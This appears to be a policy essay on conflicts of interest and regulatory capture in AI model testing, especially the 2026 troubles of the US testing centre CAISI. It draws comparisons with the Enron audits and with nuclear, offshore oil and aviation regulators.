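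### Enron and the client-pays problem

Accountants have dealt with the same conflict of interest for much longer. A publicly traded company hires an outside firm to check its accounts, mainly for investors and lenders. The company pays the firm and can replace it, so the auditor has to please the company rather than the people who depend on an honest audit.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron work in early 2001. That November Enron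 admitted it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had much more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client. When the scandal came, its clients left and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. But the partner in charge of the Enron account had built a career on it. A firm's reputation is a weaker safeguard when the person making the decision doesn't suffer most of the harm from damaging it.

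An auditor that also does consulting for the company it audits has even more to lose from a harsh report. Suppose an AI auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer for audits and $90 million for helping the developer sell its products, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing all that business by five percentage points. The auditor's expected loss from the report would be $5 million a year, compared with $500,000 if it did only the audits.

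Competition between auditors can also do harm. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (Scholl) gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Scholl criticizes proposals for government-approved private certifiers. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, made one such proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Scholl's objection also applies to the Accord, where no government approves the auditor.

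### The remedies after Enron

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It left companies paying for their own audits but changed who supervises the auditors, what else they may sell and how long they may stay. Few of these rules have an equivalent for AI:

| Remedy | What the 2002 act requires | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Public audit regulator | A board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | No federal one; California has passed laws to validate AI auditors |
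| Limits on consulting | An auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit | None in the Accord; the researchers' letter asks for a broader limit |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner must leave the account after five years | None |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance executives worked on that audit within the past year | None in the Accord; OpenAI's protocols cover "cool off periods" |
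| Choice of auditor | An independent committee of the board hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The Accord's board committee receives the auditor's reports |

The audit regulator is probably the most important of these, because the other rules depend on somebody checking that firms follow them. Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including some whose governments blocked the American board from inspecting them. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in its controls. An AI equivalent would need inspectors who can judge whether an evaluator tested a model properly, and those people are as scarce as the evaluators.

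A limit on consulting would be easier to adopt, because a developer can ask a firm to choose between auditing it and selling the developer's products. The limit would rule out Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic. The main drawback is that the large consultancies might choose the sales work, which would leave the auditing to organisations with fewer staff.

Rotating partners is less urgent, because Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo has four months. For now, evaluators are more likely to leave before they understand the company than to grow too comfortable there. That could change at Anthropic, where the partners are planning five years ahead.

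A cooling-off period would address the existing risk that AI developers will want to hire their evaluators or even buy them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence that its staff care about more than money. But a strict ban on past ties would leave evaluators short of recruits, just as it would public testing bodies.

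Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors, and an experiment in India suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Measuring pollution is also much simpler than measuring whether a model will deceive its users, and rechecking an AI audit would require the developer to grant access a second time.

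## Company influence through the body's political superiors

Paying auditors from a central pool protects them from the companies they audit, but not from whoever controls the pool. Public testing bodies have the same weakness. A minister or presidential adviser can replace a body's director, cut its budget, stop its reports or give its work to another agency, so a company that persuades either one doesn't need to influence the testers. CAISI is especially exposed because no statute protects it. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced its director, stopped its reports and gave part of its role to others. Companies were involved in some of these events, but the administration also had its own reasons.

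### Telling company influence from political control

Suppose a developer expects CAISSI to publish embarrassing test results for its new model. The developer's chief executive phones a cabinet secretary, who orders the centre to stop publishing. The testers haven't gained or hidden anything, and they may never learn about the call. Paying testers more for honest reports, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would not help, because they were already honest.

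The secretary might also give the same order without hearing from any company, perhaps for fear that a published test would help hackers, or to take control of the work from another department. These motives usually leave different evidence. If a company was behind the order, there should be signs that it made contact before the decision and wanted the result. If the motive was security, the rules should apply to every developer, including those the government favours. When officials are rivals, work tends to move from one office to another. When there is a feud with one company, that company is treated more harshly than others with similar models.

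The motives can also overlap, since a company may bring an official a real security problem. Most of what is known about CAISSI's year comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom probably worked for one of the competing offices.

### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post's unnamed sources, cited in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

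*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the change but not the reason for it. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

No one has publicly reported that a company asked for Burns's removal. Anthropic's rivals may have welcomed it, but that doesn't show they requested it. There is slightly more evidence for the security explanation, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give it unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology. But Burns had left Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the company's Mythos model at the time. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House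 chief of staff, had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's other dealings with the government, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

The feud with Anthropic is the most likely explanation. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, thought this was obvious. A better reason for hesitating over Burns would have been the one-year rule on former employers, which would normally have kept him out of tests on Anthropic's models, a serious handicap for the director of a small testing centre. But none of the accounts gives this as the reason, and officials could have considered it before Burns moved across the country and gave up valuable Anthropic stock, as Ball said he had. Other AI company researchers considering government jobs have probably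 noticed what happened to him.

### The deleted announcement and the postponed order

On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May it had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not explain why. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

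The page's removal fits competition between agencies better than company influence, since nothing suggests that any of the three companies wanted it gone. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) summarises a Washington Post story reporting that the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models while the intelligence agencies were trying to win that job.

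The evidence of industry influence on the order itself is much stronger. The draft let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on planes to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system.

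Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade him not to sign the order. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk said the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Sources told Axios that both men and Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but that doesn't establish whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before he decided.

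Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters that the executive order could get in the way of America's lead over China, and a source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation".

On 2 June he signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences in the order's testing section. The maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, and NIST would now be consulted through the commerce secretary instead of directly. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over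 delay but "lost the war".

This seems to be a case of informal influence, since people close to the industry went directly to the president and the government's maximum preview period shrank by two-thirds. But the episode falls well short of proving capture. The industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the 90-day version. A shorter preview may also have served the public better if it persuaded more companies to join the voluntary scheme.

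The draft had already put the NSA in charge of the classified tests, so the phone calls don't explain CAISI's reduced role. Under the signed order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the Commerce Department is only consulted. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI at all.

The companies have since seen more of the new arrangements than the public has. In August the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Security concerns may have justified some of the secrecy, but the government gave no clear reason for it. Outsiders can't check whether the companies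 got any changes made to the framework.

### The halt to public reports

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Unnamed sources told the paper that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported a broader instruction to stop any work similar to the work the order required. But the Journal and Transformer both found that testing continued, so the halt seems to have applied mainly to publication.

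The best-known company position was in favour of a stronger CAISI, although a developer might well prefer that nobody publish its test results. OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities in a policy blueprint that June, and the Journal's sources said the company had also talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. This counts against any theory that AI companies as a group set out to weaken their overseer.

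OpenAI also had selfish reasons to support CAISI. Security agencies might have delayed its releases, whereas it had worked with CAISI since 2024 and knew that the centre couldn't block anything. A company may reasonably prefer a skilled tester with no power over it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later called instead for an independent, industry-led body, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

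National security is a plausible reason for the halt, but officials could have removed the sensitive parts and let CAISI publish the rest. Some officials resented a new group doing work that CAISI already did, and thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. This motive is hard to separate from the security one, because an official who thinks a civilian agency is careless with secrets will want to take over its work.

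The timing gives some reason to doubt the official explanation that publication was paused while the new testing process was set up. The order allowed 60 days for that work, ending on 1 August. Congress began asking about the missing reports that month, and in November Burke described publication as still stopped. The work may have taken longer than planned.

Some test results still reached the public. According to WIRED, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X in July that his team had found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, weaker than the leading American models on key benchmarks. The finding may be correct, but if a minister decides which results to announce, the public will hear more about the ones that support the government's policy.

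### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At 5:21 the next afternoon Anthropic received the order that led it to shut both models down. The order, which Lutnick signed, gave no details of the security concern. By then Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the flaw, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

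CAISI seems to have had little say in this. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the early discussions, including Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and three White House aides, but not CAISI's director, Fall. He had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown.

Axios describes Bessent as Amazon's point of contact, while WIRED says he played virtually no role in restricting Anthropic. Both accounts would be right if he passed on the warning and left the decision to others.

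CAISI's experts became important once the government wanted a way out of the order. Fall, Cairncross and a Commerce Department under secretary met senior Anthropic staff on the Monday after the order, according to Mueller. CAISI staff then worked with the company for weeks on new safeguards, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help get the models back online. Paubox reports that CAISI tested the new filters before Anthropic deployed them.

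Jassy's call is a clear example of a company using the indirect route. Amazon went to a cabinet secretary who doesn't directly oversee AI testing and got a result in about a day. But the result was tougher treatment of an AI developer, the opposite of what people usually mean by capture. Amazon's motives are also hard to judge, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and builds competing models. If its researchers believed they had found a dangerous flaw, warning the government was responsible.

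The government had security worries of its own before the call. In April, Bessent met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks from Mythos, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. The administration had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown. According to the White House, Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company withdrew the access without needing a threat.

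Even so, the government's response looks harsh for the flaw that Amazon reported. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report considered it an overreaction. Anthropic also says it had explicit government approval to release Fable. If so, one part of the government allowed the release and another banned Fable within days.

Bad relations probably contributed. One administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us", and a source said that a change of attitude by the company might be enough to resolve the dispute. In May, Kahn had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos but that its wider release received less scrutiny. But the administration later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so Anthropic wasn't the only company that had trouble. Most likely, officials were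 genuinely worried about security and acted more harshly because they distrusted the company.

Officials also competed with each other. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross had been too slow to deal with Mythos, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. A company with a complaint could choose which of them to take it to. That gives a well-connected company an advantage over one that deals only with the testers, even if every official acts in good faith.

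### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months. It gave no reason, but an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The department had not mentioned this when it announced him as the next director in April. The later explanation may still be true. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director at the end of June, had spent weeks looking at candidates for the permanent job.

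WIRED called the resignation abrupt and noted that it followed weeks of pressing Anthropic for stronger safeguards. No report says that a company pushed him out, and there is no good evidence for a security motive or a quarrel among officials. Raman took on the centre in addition to his existing job. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

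CAISI was also missing from other work in its field. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV.

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' summary of the story, carried by CNA, gives explanations from two unnamed officials. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre. Each explanation favours the official's own side, and neither mentions a company.

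The informal reporting line that two anonymous former officials described to Burke may be part of the same change. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics told Burke they feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

A place at the White House could give CAISI's evaluations more weight, but it could also expose them to company pressure. The evaluations had little effect on the Fable decision when CAISI's director worked several levels below the people who made it. However, the leading companies also have excellent access to the White House, partly through the science council that Kratsios co-chairs, and Sacks can still reach Trump directly. A developer that disliked a draft finding could appeal to someone who now supervises the testers.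 A finding that changed after such an appeal would be evidence of this influence, but no such case is public.

The government could also acquire a financial interest in the companies. Mueller reported in June that Bessent and Lutnick had discussed how the government might hold shares in major AI developers, though the talks were at an early stage and most of the industry disliked the idea. If that happened, the Commerce Department would be testing companies that the government partly owned, and its leaders might want a favourable result even if nobody from a company asked for one.

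### Abu Dhabi, where the overseer and the developer share people

Abu Dhabi has tied the state much more closely to an AI developer. In January 2024 its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, set up the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to direct the emirate's AI policy, infrastructure and investment. He made his brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed its chairman. Tahnoon was also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and chairman of G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which develops models and builds data centres. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, joined the council as well. These were the initial appointments, and some may have changed since.

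Two of G42's leaders had seats on such a council, so the company didn't need to lobby it. Their influence on the council's decisions was mostly formal, unlike the influence of Jassy's and Sacks's phone calls. The arrangement can help a small state build an industry quickly, because the people who plan the data centres can also settle the policy and the financing.

The council's main job is to develop AI, not to test models for danger, so it is not a direct counterpart of CAISI or UK AISI. The overlap between state officials and G42's leadership matters most when the state's interest in safety conflicts with the company's interest in growth. If G42 wanted to release a model that a government tester considered unsafe, the tester might have to take the objection to officials who also ran G42.

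## Regulators separated from industry in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation

In Abu Dhabi, some of the same people oversee AI policy and run the leading AI company. Governments have combined similar roles in older industries and later tried to separate them, usually after an accident. The United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974, and offshore safety inspection from the leasing of oil fields in 2011. Japan took its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry in 2012. The problem in American aviation was different. Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's certification work, and Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in 2020.

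Most of the evidence comes from inquiries that began after a disaster. Their investigators can read internal memos and question officials, which outsiders can rarely do. But they seldom look at regulators that had equally close ties to industry but no accident, so these cases can't show how often such ties do harm.

### US nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Promotion went to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC could refuse a licence or shut a reactor down, and its five commissioners served fixed terms. The Act separated regulation from promotion far more completely than the proposals to move CAISI out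 of the Commerce Department would.

The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the new body. According to a Bowdoin College history course website (2020), which cites a 1981 work by Nelkin, they brought their industry connections and sympathies with them. The move is certain, but a course website is weak evidence for the sympathies. Probably few others could have done the work in 1975, since most other reactor specialists worked for the industry.

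On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission noted that the 1974 act was meant to separate the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power, but quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration.

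If a safety problem affected several plants, for example, NRC staff labelled it "generic", and the NRC could then license an individual plant without resolving it. This has some logic, because one plant shouldn't necessarily wait years for a solution that the whole industry needs. But it also meant that widespread problems were less likely to delay a licence than problems at a single plant.

Kemeny's group also found that the plant's training for control room operators met the NRC's rules but that the rules were shallow, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, so even an honest inspector would have passed the training.

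These findings do not show that companies captured the NRC. In the section of its overview titled *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Kemeny's group wrote that some of the old promotional philosophy survived and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also accepted that some compromise with the industry's needs was inevitable. These passages do not describe any utility pressing the NRC for a particular decision. The staff may simply have kept working to get reactors licensed, as they had at the AEC.

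Part of the failure was poor sharing of safety information, which had little to do with attitudes towards industry. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. The manufacturer and the NRC knew about the incident, but neither gave operators elsewhere a clear warning. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who led a second inquiry for the NRC, put much of the blame on poor management and the lack of any system for learning from such incidents.

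The NRC became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It paused new operating licences, ordered changes at existing plants and put more of its own inspectors on site. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept them and strengthened the chairman's powers. The NRC was no more separate from the industry than before, so the accident probably did more to change how it behaved than the 1974 act that created it.

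If Congress moved CAISI to another department, the centre would similarly take along its staff and working habits, including acting as industry's main point of contact. AI testers could also come to treat some faults as generic, meaning common to the whole industry. Many ways of getting past a model's safeguards work on several companies' models, and a developer can argue that its model shouldn't wait for a solution nobody has. Anthropic made a similar argument when it played down the flaw in Fable 5. Testers can have good reason not to single out one company for such a fault, but they should still count it.

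### Japanese nuclear power

Before 2011 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Another part of METI promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two during their careers. Some then retired into industry jobs, a practice common across the Japanese civil service and known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at power companies over 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, ran the ministry's energy agency until August 2010 and joined the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) as an adviser in January 2011.

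Sixty-eight people in half a century isn't many, and Ishida came from the side of METI that promoted nuclear power. But a NISA official had a reason to be lenient even without hoping for a job at TEPCO. Their next post might well be in an office whose job was to keep the reactors running, and METI decided on promotions.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, whose ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. beSpacific's *Report* quotes them as calling the accident "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. They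 blamed the organisations and the regulatory system rather than the competence of any individual.

The members also wrote that regulators had either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisation's interest first, as Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) reports. They gave specific examples:

- NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but NISA never made TEPCO protect the plant against one.
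- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. NISA learned of these measures and did not pass them on to Japanese operators.
- The power companies' federation lobbied against rules that would have required changes to existing reactors, partly because it feared lawsuits and shutdowns.

The findings on NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, come much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the Three Mile Island findings do. The examples form a pattern, the industry acted to bring it about, and the public was badly harmed. The inquiry put less weight on jobs than on the staff's lack of expertise to challenge the companies. NISA let the companies apply many safety measures voluntarily.

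One inquiry's findings are not conclusive, especially about intent. Four commissions investigated the Fukushima accident, and *Lessons From Fukushima*, an article that compares them, found that the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased. The commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, had the advantage that it could ask the Diet to compel evidence and that neither TEPCO nor the ministries controlled it.

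The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The law bars the authority's staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power, a restriction Japanese officials call the no-return rule. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases. Staff who can't return to METI's energy agency have less reason to worry about its opinion of them.

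The rule had an awkward start. Most of the authority's first employees came from NISA. In January 2013 Tetsuo Nayuki, a senior official, gave the Japan Atomic Power Company a draft report on a geological fault under its Tsuruga plant before the authority published it. The authority reprimanded Nayuki and sent him back to his previous employer, the education ministry, which was responsible for nuclear research.

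The rule also doesn't stop people arriving from METI. In 2022, for the first time, former METI officials held all three of the highest posts in the authority's secretariat. That summer, secretariat staff met METI officials at least seven times about changing the law so that reactors could run for more than 60 years. The five commissioners had not yet taken up the subject in public. The meetings became public after the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, obtained documents about them. The secretariat denied coordinating the policy with METI. In February 2023 the commissioners, who are usually unanimous, approved new rules on ageing reactors by four votes to one.

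The authority has been much tougher than NISA on individual plants. In 2021 it effectively barred TEPCO from restarting its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures, and it lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first rejection under the post-Fukushima standards, and the applicant, Japan Atomic Power, was the company that had received the leaked draft.

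The no-return rule may have contributed to these decisions. But Japan also adopted new safety standards and a new kind of commission, and no official wanted to approve a reactor that might have an accident like Fukushima's, so nobody can isolate the rule's effect. The rule probably also makes recruitment harder, since a METI engineer who joins the authority gives up a future career at the ministry.

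Britain and the United States both have AI testing bodies inside ministries that promote AI, so a similar rule could matter there. For example, it might stop a CAISI evaluator from moving to the Commerce Department's export centre in San Francisco. It would not stop a move to OpenAI, which would probably appeal more to the evaluator. The inquiry's point about expertise applies more directly. The inquiry criticised NISA for letting companies apply safety measures voluntarily, and most AI testing today is also voluntary.

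### US offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency set up in 1982, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the platforms for safety. By 2008 it was collecting more than $8 billion a year. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill thought that combining these roles gave the agency "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Congress did little to correct this because, as the commission pointed out, none of its committees oversaw offshore safety separately from oil production and royalties.

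In a 2008 memorandum, *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees*, Devaney, the department's inspector general, reported that nearly a third of the staff who sold the government's share of oil and gas had accepted gifts from companies they dealt with. Two of them had together accepted gifts at least 135 times. Some staff also had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These staff handled revenue and had no role in safety, so their behaviour is evidence of the agency's culture but not of how it conducted inspections.

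A later case did involve a regulatory decision. Donald Howard, an MMS regional supervisor in New Orleans, accepted two hunting trips, a fishing trip and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He then improperly sent Rowan a letter, apparently at its request, ordering it to salvage a rig that had sunk in a hurricane. The letter seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. The MMS dismissed Howard in 2007, and a court later sentenced him to a year's probation for not reporting gifts.

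The gifts were worth less than 0.01% of the insurance claim. Investigators didn't establish that the gifts bought the letter, but if the gifts did, a company can influence an official with gifts worth far less than it stands to gain.

Friendship seems to have mattered more than gifts among the platform inspectors. Kendall (2010), in *Island Operating Company, et. al*, described an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors had often known company staff since childhood. They had worked on the same platforms and went hunting together. When a friend at an oil company asked one inspector whether he took bribes, he replied that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later told investigators that he had never neglected his duties in return for a gift. Both statements could be true, but the first is alarming because it suggests he would have been lenient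 with his friends even without gifts.

Kendall also reported the case of an inspector who had previously worked for the Island Operating Company. He inspected platforms operated by the company 47 times and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 he began discussing a job with the company. He then inspected four more of its platforms, recorded no violations, and left to work there in August.

Four inspections are too few to show much, although the result looks bad. At his earlier rate of about one violation for every three inspections, he would have found nothing in four roughly a quarter of the time by luck. Whatever he found, the ethics rules required him to stay out of those inspections. The 16 earlier violations show that he was willing to write up a company he used to work for.

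A wider evaluation, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010), found more ordinary problems that probably did more damage. The agency had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Fewer than 3% of inspections there were unannounced, compared with 92% in the Pacific region. Some operators stopped risky work until the inspector had left. Only 39% of the inspectors surveyed thought they had enough training. The industry provided much of that training, and some inspectors relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

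Inspectors also said that platform workers would tell them "there goes my bonus" to discourage them from recording a violation, and 42% of inspectors felt that headquarters didn't give them enough direction and support. Companies could also look for a more sympathetic official. One operator that wanted an exemption from the rules asked an engineer in New Orleans, who told it to wait, and then got approval from the office in Houma. The New Orleans engineer refused again, but the operator went ahead anyway. The agency shut the facility down the next day.

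The share of inspections that led to a violation ranged from 15% in Lake Charles to 38% in Lake Jackson, Texas. The friendships in Lake Charles may not explain why its rate was the lowest, because three other Gulf offices had rates of 17% or 18%, and the platforms differed in age and type.

The explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a separate office that year. In October 2011 it divided the remaining duties between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that the spill commission's chairmen thought an early version of the plan didn't go far enough, because the same senior official still oversaw both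 leasing and safety. One chairman, William Reilly, wanted a safety director with a fixed term, whom a new administration couldn't easily replace (KUNC, 2011).

The split gave safety more attention from the department's leaders. In *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said that a safety official now automatically attended the department's regular leadership meetings. Before that, safety had mostly come up after an incident.

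The work changed much more slowly. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that BSEE still investigated accidents under procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. BSEE had also reversed one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had environmental staff in the field start reporting to headquarters, so that regional managers focused on production couldn't overrule them. In 2015 it put them back under the regional managers without documenting why.

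By 2021 BSEE had carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO removed the restructuring from its list of high-risk programmes, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). But another GAO audit that year found that BSEE and its predecessors had let companies leave over 97% of disused pipeline mileage on the Gulf seabed since the 1960s, though companies are generally required to remove it.

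In 2026 the Trump administration recombined offshore leasing and safety regulation in one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced the plan in April and signed the order on 10 July. Burgum promised that the new agency would keep the existing safety standards, while an environmental group called the merger a handout to the oil industry, as AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) reported. The industry's trade association welcomed the merger. A lawyer who lobbies for the association told Northey and Stevenson that the companies hadn't pushed for it.

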